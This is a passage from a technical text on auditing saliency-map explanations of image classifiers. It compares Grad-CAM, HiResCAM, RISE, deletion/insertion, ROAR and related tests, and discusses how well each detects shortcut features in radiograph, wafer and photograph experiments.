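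Maps for different images can legitimately look similar when the subject is always in the same place, as in chest radiographs. Shifting the image helps to show whether the similarity comes from the subject's position or from the network. If the network reduces the image by a factor of 32, moving the radiograph 64 pixels to the left should move the bright area about two cells to the left. If the bright area doesn't move, its position probably comes from the network's design or weights rather than from the patient.

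Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, found a clear failure of this kind. They trained networks on about 173,000 labelled maps of silicon wafers, each showing which chips were defective. The networks sorted each map into one of eight defect patterns, such as a ring at the edge or a cluster in the centre, or into a ninth class for no pattern. A ResNet-18 with added attention modules and a DenseNet-121 both reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the nine classes) of 0.901.

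The ResNet's Grad-CAM maps had nearly the same bright patch in the upper left for every class. In the DenseNet's maps, the patch was usually in the lower right or lower left, and the two networks' maps rarely agreed on the same wafer. The rank correlation between the maps and the positions of the defective chips averaged 0.037 for the ResNet and 0.015 for the DenseNet. A patch that hardly moves when the defect does cannot show where the defect is. The disagreement between the networks would not by itself prove that the maps were wrong, since two accurate networks can use different evidence.

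Jia and colleagues checked their code for mistakes. They confirmed that the gradients were not zero and that they had used the predicted class's score from before the softmax, and they found that removing Grad-CAM's ReLU made little difference to how the networks compared. The low resolution may be partly responsible. The wafer images were only 64 by 64 pixels, and the standard versions of these networks would reduce them to a 2 by 2 grid, so the maps could at best highlight a quadrant, though this does not explain why they kept highlighting the same one.

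To measure faithfulness, the researchers set pixels to zero, from brightest to dimmest on the map, and averaged the predicted class's probability over the whole process. A lower average is better, because removing the pixels that matter should make the probability fall early. They repeated this with pixels in random order, and with maps from RISE, a method that covers the image with thousands of random masks and records how the probability changes.

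| Network | Grad-CAM | Random order | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with attention modules | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 |

Grad-CAM identified influential pixels about as well as random selection. RISE did far better on the same networks, so such pixels existed and Grad-CAM missed them. This failure could not be inferred from an accuracy of 90 per cent.

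Jia and colleagues also tested a small vision transformer, using a map built from its attention weights. That map scored 0.221 when the researchers set pixels to zero and 0.693 when they blurred them instead. With blurring, the ResNet's Grad-CAM maps scored best of the four networks, at 0.559. The ranking of networks therefore depends on how the pixels are altered.

Grad-CAM also does not fail in this way on every inspection task. On 256-by-256-pixel photographs of manufactured goods, with networks pretrained on ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 0.413 for the ResNet and 0.671 for the DenseNet, while RISE scored 0.886 and 0.938. A supplier of an inspection system needs results for its own images, at the resolution it uses.

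Suppliers sometimes offer a map's stability as evidence, meaning that the map barely changes when the image is slightly rotated, shifted or made noisy. Stability can't replace the image test, because a map that was identical for every image would get a perfect stability score of 1. The DenseNet's wafer maps averaged 0.891, but Jia and colleagues warn that these maps may have been consistently unfaithful.

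### Why a map can pass and still be wrong

Suppose a program computes a faithful map for each radiograph and then flips it from left to right by mistake. The flipped map still changes when the weights, the class or the image changes. Flipping two maps does not change the rank correlation between them, so the program gets the same results as a correct one in the weight and class tests. But its maps highlight the right lung when the network used the left. Shifting the image sideways would expose this mistake, because the bright area would move the wrong way, but it would not expose a map that was always displaced by two cells.

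The tests can only rule out maps that ignore the model, the class or the image. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that responding to all three is too weak a requirement to distinguish between most available methods. Williamson and colleagues' results for VGG-19 also show that a method can be insensitive to the class and still highlight pixels that affect the output. LayerCAM, a variant that weights each activation by its own positive gradient, failed the class test, but removing its brightest 5 per cent of pixels lowered the network's confidence by an average of 15 percentage points, compared with 13 for CASE, which passed.

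## Testing whether the model used the highlighted regions

To show that a highlighted region affected the score, an auditor needs either a proof that links each part of the map to the score, or an experiment that alters the image and measures how the score changes. HiResCAM has such a proof for some networks. Deletion, insertion and retraining tests are experiments, and researchers still disagree about how to run them.

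### How averaging misplaces importance

Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, the average of its gradients over all positions, so it cannot show that a network uses a pattern in one place and ignores it in another. For example, a network's last convolutional layer might output one feature map with two positions, and a linear layer might multiply each position by its own weight and add the results to get the class score. If the activations are (3, 3) and the linear layer's weights are (2, 0), the score is 6, all of it from the first position. The gradients equal the linear layer's weights, so their average is 1 and the raw Grad-CAM map is (3, 3), which marks both positions as equally important even though the second has no effect on the score.

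Draelos and Carin designed HiResCAM to avoid this. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position and then adds up the channels:

$$H_i^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A_i^k}\,A_i^k$$

In the example, this gives (6, 0). Other activations and weights produce worse errors in Grad-CAM:

| Activations | Final weights | Score | Grad-CAM, raw | HiResCAM, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
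| (3, 3) | (2, 0) | 6 | (3, 3) | (6, 0) |
| (1, 3) | (2, 0) | 2 | (1, 3) | (2, 0) |
| (3, 1) | (2, −2) | 4 | (0, 0) | (6, −2) |

With activations of (1, 3), the Grad-CAM map is brightest at the second position, which has no effect on the network's score. With weights of (2, −2), the gradients average to zero, so the map is blank even though both positions affect the score.

### HiResCAM's guarantee

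HiResCAM has a guarantee for networks in which a single linear layer follows the last convolutional layer. The class score is then a sum with one term for each position in each channel:

$$S^c = b^c + \sum_i \sum_k w_{k,i}^c\,A_i^k$$

The gradient of the score with respect to $A_i^k$ is the weight $w_{k,i}^c$. HiResCAM's value at position $i$ is therefore $\sum_k w_{k,i}^c A_i^k$, which is exactly what that position adds to the score. An auditor can check this on a supplier's model by setting every activation at one position to zero and confirming that the score falls by that position's value.

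Under global average pooling, all positions in a channel have the same gradient, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce the same map at the layer that feeds the pooling. Suppliers of standard ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet classifiers gain nothing by switching to HiResCAM at that layer. When the linear layer has a separate weight for each position, the two methods differ and HiResCAM is the better choice. They also differ at earlier layers and in networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. In those cases, neither method is guaranteed to highlight the regions the model used, because the gradient is only a local rate of change.

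To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to remove the global average pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121. They measured how far each map was from the locations the model used. The distance was 0 for HiResCAM in all 20 classes of VOC 2012 and 0.63 to 3.03 for Grad-CAM. The zeros follow from the proof, so they are not further evidence for HiResCAM. The Grad-CAM distances show that the two methods disagree on trained networks as well as in constructed examples.

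The researchers also showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps without saying which method had produced each map. Five workers per pair judged which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object, giving 3,750 answers. Workers chose Grad-CAM more often than HiResCAM as the bigger map in 16 of the 20 classes, as the smoother one in all 20, and as the more focused one in 18. These questions measure plausibility, and Grad-CAM did better on them even though its maps did not match the score. A supplier that chose its method by appearance would probably pick Grad-CAM.

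Averaging can also make a sound model look faulty. Draelos and Carin show two chest CT scans in which a model had detected lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, so an auditor relying on Grad-CAM could wrongly reject the model.

They suggest judging the model itself by how much an exact map overlaps the object. The overlap, which is the area the map and object share divided by the total area they cover together, averaged about 29 per cent on both networks. They infer that the models relied partly on the background. The low overlap is weak evidence for this, because a map that lay entirely within the object but covered only a third of it would score 33 per cent. For an audit, the share of the map's positive values that falls outside the object is more informative.

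### A network cut off from part of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a network that could not use the bottom of the image, so that they would know part of the correct saliency map in advance. They removed the last pooling layer from VGG-16, which left a final grid of 14 by 14 cells. They then fixed at zero every weight connecting the lowest nine rows of this grid to the first fully connected layer, so the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24 per cent of the image, could not affect the output. The network still classified 66.5 per cent of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same design without this restriction.

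The researchers made two test sets, each with one image for each of 100 kinds of animal. In the first set, the top 170 rows of each image come from one ImageNet photograph and the bottom 54 from another of the same class. The join is obvious, so for the second set they used an image generator and prompted it for one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind. They cropped the results so that one animal lay mostly in the unusable area.

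Their measure compares the values in the bottom 54 rows of the enlarged map with the values in the whole map:

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert M_{\text{bottom}}\rVert_2}{\lVert M\rVert_2}$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. A correct map scores 0 and a uniformly bright one scores 49 per cent. Because of the squaring, a score of 22.7 per cent means about 5 per cent of the map's squared brightness is in the unusable area.

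| Method | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Score-CAM finds its channel weights by masking the image, and Ablation-CAM finds them by removing channels. Neither uses gradients, but both still apply one weight to a whole channel, and they fail in the same way. HiResCAM's guarantee does not cover this network, which has three fully connected layers. HiResCAM scores 0 because the zero weights make every gradient in the lowest nine rows zero.

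The experiment shows that Grad-CAM can still make this mistake after a network is trained on a realistic task. A supplier whose network has several fully connected layers therefore can't assume that a bright region in a Grad-CAM map affected the score. The experiment doesn't show how often the mistake occurs on ordinary networks, because it deliberately blocked a quarter of the image, which no supplier would do.

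Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler network with one convolutional layer, a pooling layer that keeps the largest value in each block, and one linear layer that does not use the lower half of the grid. The filters and the remaining weights are random. If the network has more than 20 filters, the average Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not completely black, including in the unused half. Intuitively, random weights make the raw map as likely to be positive as negative at a given position, and the ReLU removes only the negative values, so the average is above zero.

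The theorem concerns averages over untrained networks. The researchers cite work showing that some networks stay close to their initial weights during training, but their experiment is better evidence about trained networks. The theorem also does not apply to networks with global average pooling, which give every position in a channel the same weight and so cannot ignore half the grid.

### From cells to pixels

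HiResCAM's attributions are exact for the cells of the final grid, but an auditor wants to know which pixels the model used. The two differ because each cell depends on a patch of the image, called its receptive field, that is much larger than the block of pixels beneath it. A 3 by 3 filter covers three pixel rows, and a second such filter on top of it covers five. After a pooling layer halves the grid, neighbouring cells are two pixels apart, so each further filter adds four rows instead of two. By the last convolution of VGG-16, the receptive field is 196 pixels high, although the cells are only 16 pixels apart.

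This explains a fault in HiResCAM's maps of the blocked network. The linear layers can use only the top five rows of cells, whose blocks end at pixel row 80, but the fifth row's receptive fields extend down to pixel row 170.

| Pixel rows | Can affect the score | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 88 | Yes | Can be bright | Can be bright |
| 89 to 170 | Yes | Can be bright | Always blank |
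| 171 to 224 | No | Can be bright | Always blank |

The enlarged HiResCAM map is blank over 61 per cent of the image. This blank area includes the 24 per cent of the image that the network cannot use, but the other 37 per cent can still affect the score.

The same problem affects pooled networks, where Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map. A central cell in ResNet-50's last layer has a receptive field larger than a 224-pixel image, so a bright cell over the lung could in principle be activated by a hospital tag in the corner. Pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually have more influence than those at its edge, so the map is still a reasonable guide to where to look. But even when the cells' contributions add up exactly to the score, this does not prove that the pixels beneath a bright cell produced it. The auditor has to change those pixels to establish whether they did.

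### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two tests that do this systematically. The deletion test, which the wafer-inspection study also used, works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their value on the map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a fixed value, such as zero.
3. Run the classifier and record the probability of the predicted class.
4. Repeat with the next group of pixels until none are left.
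5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

In the deletion test, a small area under the probability curve is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

Suppose a radiograph has four equal regions: a hospital tag, the left lung, the right lung and the rest. With all four covered, the classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 0.1. Uncovering the tag adds 0.6, uncovering each lung adds 0.1 and uncovering the rest adds nothing. One saliency map ranks the regions as left lung, right lung, tag, rest. Another ranks them as tag, left lung, right lung, rest.

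| Share removed or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, lung-first map | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| Deletion, tag-first map | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Insertion, lung-first map | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.475 |
| Insertion, tag-first map | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.725 |

The map that ranks the tag first does better on both tests, although a radiologist would find the other map more convincing. The test scores don't depend on human judgement, which is their main advantage over measures of overlap with an outlined object.

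A single area is hard to interpret without a comparison. Wang and colleagues describe a variant that also removes the pixels in reverse order and takes the area between the two curves. In the example, the tag-first map scores 0.725 − 0.275 = 0.45, and the lung-first map scores 0.475 − 0.525 = −0.05. Random orders score zero on average, so the lung-first map does no better than a random order.

The two tests can also favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which proposes another mapping method, found that sharper maps did better on deletion, while more spread-out maps did better on insertion. A spread-out map restores secondary evidence sooner. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a comparison of nine methods on 200 bird photographs, Grad-CAM came first on deletion but sixth on insertion. A supplier could report only the test with the better result, so an auditor should ask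 for both.

### The objection that masked images are unnatural

A radiograph with blacked-out regions differs from the images the classifier was trained on, so its output may change because the image is unfamiliar, even if the covered pixels were unimportant. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the information was still there and the original network had failed to use it.

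One response is to choose a better fill for the hidden pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that restoring an oval region on a plain background could make a classifier predict "balloon", so they used a blurred background for insertion. They kept a constant fill for deletion because a good classifier can often identify what a small patch contained even after it is blurred.

The choice of fill affects which method ranks best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the deletion ranking changed considerably with the fill. They prove that this can happen even in a linear model. With a fill of zero, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are among the optimal methods, but if the test adds random noise to the pixels instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal.

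Setting pixels to zero and adding noise to them can rank the same pixels differently. Suppose a linear model has two pixels with values (6, 1) and weights (1, 3). Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the score by 6, while setting the second to zero lowers it by only 3. But adding the same amount of noise to each pixel changes the score three times as much at the second. Both rankings are valid because they measure the effects of different changes. An auditor should therefore fill the region with values that represent the change that matters, such as the absence of a tag.

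Insertion rankings were more stable, but for a poor reason, since Picard and colleagues found that 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. Most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly natural. *Making Sense of Dependence* also prefers deletion, because deletion starts from the real image.

Another option is to have a generative model fill the removed region with plausible content. Picard and colleagues object that this can restore the evidence. If a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow around them, the generative model will replace both the snow and the dog with snow. The objection is weaker for a hospital tag, because nothing around the tag would normally lead the generative model to draw another one.

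Their solution is to compute a separate fill for each classifier by searching for an image that produces zero activations just before the final layer. This fill removed information while staying closer to the training data than the standard fills did, but the search may not find the best such image. They also ran the classifier on images made entirely of fill, and most of the standard fills still led to confident predictions. An auditor can easily repeat this check. If an all-black image gets a high pneumonia score, for example, black is a poor fill.

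### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues propose a different solution, called remove and retrain, or ROAR:

1. Draw a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of each image's highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat for other shares, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels.

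The new network was trained on images with missing pixels, so the gaps themselves no longer cause errors. If its accuracy falls much further than it does when pixels are removed at random, the map identified pixels that carried information about the label.

The researchers first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first, and removed them in that order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

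On three large image collections, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad did no better than random selection. A variant of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them did much better. The study did not include Grad-CAM. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later tested Grad-CAM on small photographs, where it did slightly better than the method the paper proposes. The paper suggests that Grad-CAM benefited from its smooth maps, and smoothing the proposed method's maps closed the gap.

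Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, investigated this bias by removing half of each image in a set of bird photographs, without using a model to choose the pixels. The retrained network was 71 per cent accurate when they removed scattered pixels, but only 28 per cent accurate when they removed a single random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a network can fill in scattered gaps much more easily than one large hole.

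They then blurred the maps from several methods before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Grad-CAM was an exception. Its results were inconclusive, probably because its maps were already coarse. When a supplier presents a good ROAR score for Grad-CAM, the auditor should therefore ask how random regions of similar size and smoothness would have scored.

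The shape of the removed area can also reveal the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a network that reports whether an object is on the left or right of an image, in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. A good map leads the test to remove the object, but the new network can infer the answer from the position of the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

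Their alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), fills each gap with values estimated from the surrounding pixels plus a little noise, which makes the gap harder to detect. It needs no retraining and reduces computation by up to 99 per cent. Song and colleagues found that ROAD still favours smooth maps, since blurring the maps improved their results in 78 of 81 comparisons.

The most serious limitation of ROAR for an audit is that it tests a different model. Suppose the supplier's classifier relies entirely on a hospital tag and its maps correctly highlight the tag. ROAR removes the tag from every image and trains a new network, which may learn to recognize pneumonia from the lungs. Accuracy may fall only from 90 to 88 per cent, which would make the correct map look almost worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs from the original and that redundant features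 can hide a drop in accuracy. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) argues that ROAR does not measure the same thing as deletion.

Sarpong and Commey still consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests because it explicitly controls for unnatural images. That may justify using it to compare methods in research, but in an audit it would test retrained networks instead of the one being audited. It also requires training 25 networks for each method, assuming five removal levels and five training runs at each, as in the original study.

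### Fine-tuning once

As a compromise, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, continue training the existing network on its usual images, but with one randomly chosen patch blanked out in half of them. The patch's position does not depend on the image, the label or the map, so it reveals nothing about the class, and one network is enough to test every mapping method.

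One way to test whether the model used the highlighted regions is to blank out each patch of a test image in turn, record how far the class score falls, and compute the rank correlation between these falls and the saliency map's totals for the same patches. If the map's totals for four patches are (8, 5, 2, 1) and the score falls by (2.0, 3.0, 0.5, 0.1), the two rankings differ only in the order of the top two patches, and the correlation is 0.8.

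The extra training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images only slightly, from 76.1 to 76.9 per cent. On images missing the patch whose removal did the most damage, it raised accuracy from 41.9 to 54.0 per cent. Part of the original drop in accuracy must therefore have come from the model's unfamiliarity with blank patches.

Fine-tuning still produces a slightly different model from the one in service. A supplier can avoid this by blanking out random patches during the original training, so that the deployed classifier can already handle them. The test also removes only one patch at a time, so it misses redundant evidence. If a radiograph has two tags and either one is enough to trigger the prediction, removing one will not change the prediction.

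### Testing a single highlighted region

These tests mostly compare mapping methods across many images, but a supplier's claim is usually about a particular region in a particular image. An auditor can adapt the deletion test to that claim:

1. Fix a rule for turning the map into a region, such as all cells above half the maximum, before looking at any results.
2. Cover the region and record the change in the class score. Use at least two fills that give no strong prediction on their own.
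3. Cover areas of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image, and record those changes too.
4. Cover everything except the highlighted region, and check how much of the score remains.

Suppose covering the highlighted part of the lung lowers the pneumonia score by 2.0, while covering any one of 20 other areas lowers it by at most 0.4. This supports the claim that the model used the highlighted region. If covering one of the other areas lowers the score by 3.0, the model may well have used the highlighted region, but the map failed to highlight a more important one. If covering any single area makes little difference, different areas may contain redundant evidence, and the auditor should cover areas in pairs before concluding that the highlighted region had no effect.

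## Searching for shortcuts with saliency maps

Saliency maps have exposed real shortcuts. CAM heatmaps helped Zech and colleagues discover that their network recognized hospital systems partly by the metal token in the corner of the radiograph. In another case, which Adebayo and colleagues cite, Ribeiro and colleagues showed that a network identified wolves by the snow behind them. They used LIME, which hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. In both cases, the inspected images contained the feature, and a person could see that it had nothing to do with the task. An auditor who does not know what to look for may only have images without the shortcut, or may not notice it when it is visible.

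### Planted tags, stripes and blur

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues that opens with the knee-arthritis network tested this harder kind of search. The researchers planted shortcuts in three sets of images: hand radiographs for judging the stage of a child's bone development, knee radiographs for grading arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand radiographs, for example, they pasted the tag onto the training images of children in the stage before puberty, then trained a network on the altered set.

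They identified the networks that relied on the shortcut without using maps. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network had not assigned to the class that carried it in training, added the signal, and measured the share that switched to that class. They called a network spurious if the share was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. These thresholds suit an experiment that needs two clearly different groups, but the lower one is too lenient for an audit, because a classifier that changed 9 per cent of its diagnoses when someone added a tag would count as normal.

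The study tested four pixel-level methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. It did not test Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++, so its figures do not carry over directly to coarse maps. Three measures, all based on the similarity index SSIM, summarize the results:

- Known signal detection compares the spurious network's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
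- Cause for concern compares the spurious and normal networks' maps of images without the signal. A high value is bad, because a reviewer who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
- False alarm compares the two networks' maps of images with the signal. A high value is bad here too, because the maps look alike whether or not the network uses the signal. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map for the spurious one.

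For the tag in the hand radiographs, the averages were:

| Measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. On that scale, all four methods highlighted the tag reasonably well when the network relied on it and the image contained it. Guided backpropagation did best but also produced the most false alarms, as one would expect of a method that draws most visible edges.

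The false alarms were worst for the dog photographs. The normal network's plain gradient maps had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map for the tag, compared with 0.71 for the spurious network's maps. Some of this similarity may come from large dark areas that the maps share, but a tag that is bright in a map doesn't prove that the network uses it.

Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that maps of untagged images would not alert a reviewer to the shortcut. Their cause-for-concern figures support this conclusion less strongly than they suggest. Values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean weak similarity, so the two networks' maps did differ. However, noisy gradient maps from any two separately trained networks would probably differ, and a reviewer usually has only one network to look at. The conclusion depends on whether people can recognize such a difference as a warning sign, which the figures don't measure.

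All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. A heatmap can show that the background matters, but not that the blur is the reason.

### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants to study how people interpret the maps. About half had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they would be to recommend each dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious signals.

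Participants saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation. One was a set of SmoothGrad maps. Another was TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. The third was a ranking of the training images that most influenced the prediction. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
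|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training image ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Uninformed participants did not conclusively reject the defective models with any of the explanations. With SmoothGrad maps, their median rating for a spurious model was 3, one point lower than with predictions alone. That is the middle of the scale, and a reviewer who gave that rating might well approve the classifier. Telling participants about possible signals did not lower the SmoothGrad rating further. Only informed participants with TCAV gave spurious models a median below 3, and TCAV can test for a tag only if someone has already thought of tags as a possible signal.

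Radiologists might spot a tag on a radiograph more easily than these participants spotted signals in dog photographs, and a single Grad-CAM patch may be easier to read than a SmoothGrad map. A supplier arguing either point would need its own study to support it.

### Signs that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that maps can contain evidence of a shortcut even when people fail to notice it. They also criticized the three measures. The cause-for-concern measure hardly distinguished ideal heatmaps, which they constructed to highlight exactly what each network used, from pure noise. Its value was 0.991 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.996 for the noise.

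The researchers replaced the human reviewer with a classifier. For each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that relied on the artefact and 100 that did not, each from different starting weights. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using Integrated Gradients maps from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on maps from the remaining 60, where guessing would be right half the time.

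| Images | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, all images | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, other classes without the artefact | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 3dshapes, all images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 3dshapes, other classes without the artefact | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The rows for other classes are the most surprising. These images did not contain the artefact or belong to the class the artefact predicted, and Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the 3dshapes maps that would alert a person to a shortcut. Learning a shortcut had apparently changed how the network processed unrelated images.

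This is only a partial reply, because the classifier learned from 140 networks, and the researchers knew which had been trained with a particular artefact and which without it. An auditor searching for an unknown shortcut has no such collection. Both datasets also consist of simple computer-drawn shapes, and the large difference in accuracy between them suggests that results for radiographs could be very different too.

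### Two Grad-CAM experiments that seem to disagree

Two recent experiments tested whether Grad-CAM reveals a shortcut in images that do not contain it. One is in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook with runnable code, written largely by an AI model. A small network was trained to distinguish cats from cars, using 300 photographs of each. A second network was trained on the same photographs, but with a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top-left corner of every car photograph. The experiment counted how often the brightest point of a saliency map fell where the square had been.

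| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Plain gradient peak at the marker's location | Grad-CAM peak at the marker's location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | With marker | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean | Without marker | 86.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Shortcut | With marker | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Shortcut | Without marker | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

The accuracy figures show that the second network relied on the marker. Grad-CAM found the marker in every image that contained it. Birchfield takes the 92 per cent figure for images without a marker as a reason to trust Grad-CAM more than the plain gradient when the shortcut is not visible.

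In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows. They put a red square in the bottom-right corner of the training images that contained sheep, and the network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep and gave no hint of the square. The researchers say this is expected, since the square is not in that image.

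Grad-CAM's mechanism supports them, because a channel that detects red squares adds nothing to the map where there is no red square. The plain gradient can point to a missing feature, because brightening the pixels in an empty corner would begin to create the marker. This makes the textbook's 56 per cent for the plain gradient easier to explain than its 92 per cent for Grad-CAM.

The clean network's rate of 0 per cent makes it unlikely that this type of network always produces a bright top-left corner. However, that rate comes only from images with the marker, so the comparison lacks the most relevant figure, which is how often the clean network's maps peak in that corner of unmarked images.

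One possible explanation is that some maps were blank. A network that recognizes cars by the marker may detect no positive evidence for "car" in an unmarked photograph, so the ReLU sets the whole map to zero. When all values are equal, common software returns the first position as the maximum, which is the top-left corner, where the marker had been. Each blank map would then count as a success. The chapter does not report how many maps were blank. Repeating the experiment with the marker in another corner would show whether this happened.

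The location of a peak also doesn't show how strong it is. Networks usually pad the edges of an image with zeros, which creates an artificial edge. This edge might slightly activate a channel that detects white squares. If the channel responded even less everywhere else, this weak response would be the peak.

Both results could also be correct. Bacha and George show a single image, and the map also peaked outside the corner for 8 per cent of the textbook's unmarked images. A small network trained from scratch on 600 photographs may also have learned little besides the marker, while a pretrained ResNet-18 already has features that respond to animals. Bacha and George also do not say which target class they used, and if the sheep map explains the prediction "cow", it cannot show evidence for "sheep". Because the evidence is so limited, an auditor should not expect Grad-CAM to reveal a shortcut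 in images that lack it.

Bacha and George propose searching the training images for the cause of an error instead. Their method compares how the misclassified image and each training image would change the network's weights in a training step, and selects the training images whose effect is most similar to that of the misclassified image. It then maps each selected image by computing the gradient of this similarity with respect to the image's pixels. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and the map highlighted the square.

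They also tested the maps on 1,000 pairs of small photographs, each made up of a training image and a test image. They kept the 10 per cent of pixels in the training image that scored highest on the map, replaced the rest with the average colour and trained the network on the result for one step. The loss, a measure of error, fell by 0.156 on the test image, compared with 0.083 when they kept randomly chosen pixels instead. The method finds influential pixels, but an auditor can use it only with access to the training data.

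### Comparing maps across a dataset

A pattern that is too faint to notice in one map may be obvious across a thousand. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, developed a method called OSCAR to test for such patterns. The auditor needs a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, and three networks: the one under audit, a reference network trained for the same task on data in which the attribute is balanced, and a network trained to predict the attribute itself. The procedure is as follows:

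1. Draw maps from all three networks for the same test images.
2. Divide each map into regions and rank them by average brightness.
3. Take the median rank of each region over all images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Correlate the audited network's ranking with the attribute network's ranking, after removing what the reference network's ranking explains.

The last step gives a partial correlation. If $r_{TA}$ is the correlation between the audited and attribute networks, and $r_{TR}$ and $r_{AR}$ are their correlations with the reference network, it is:

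$$r_{TA\cdot R} = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TR}\,r_{AR}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TR}^2)(1-r_{AR}^2)}}$$

For example, if $r_{TA}$ is 0.8 and the two networks' correlations with the reference are 0.5 and 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.76. If $r_{TA}$ were 0.2, the partial correlation would be 0, because each network's resemblance to the reference would fully account for their resemblance to each other.

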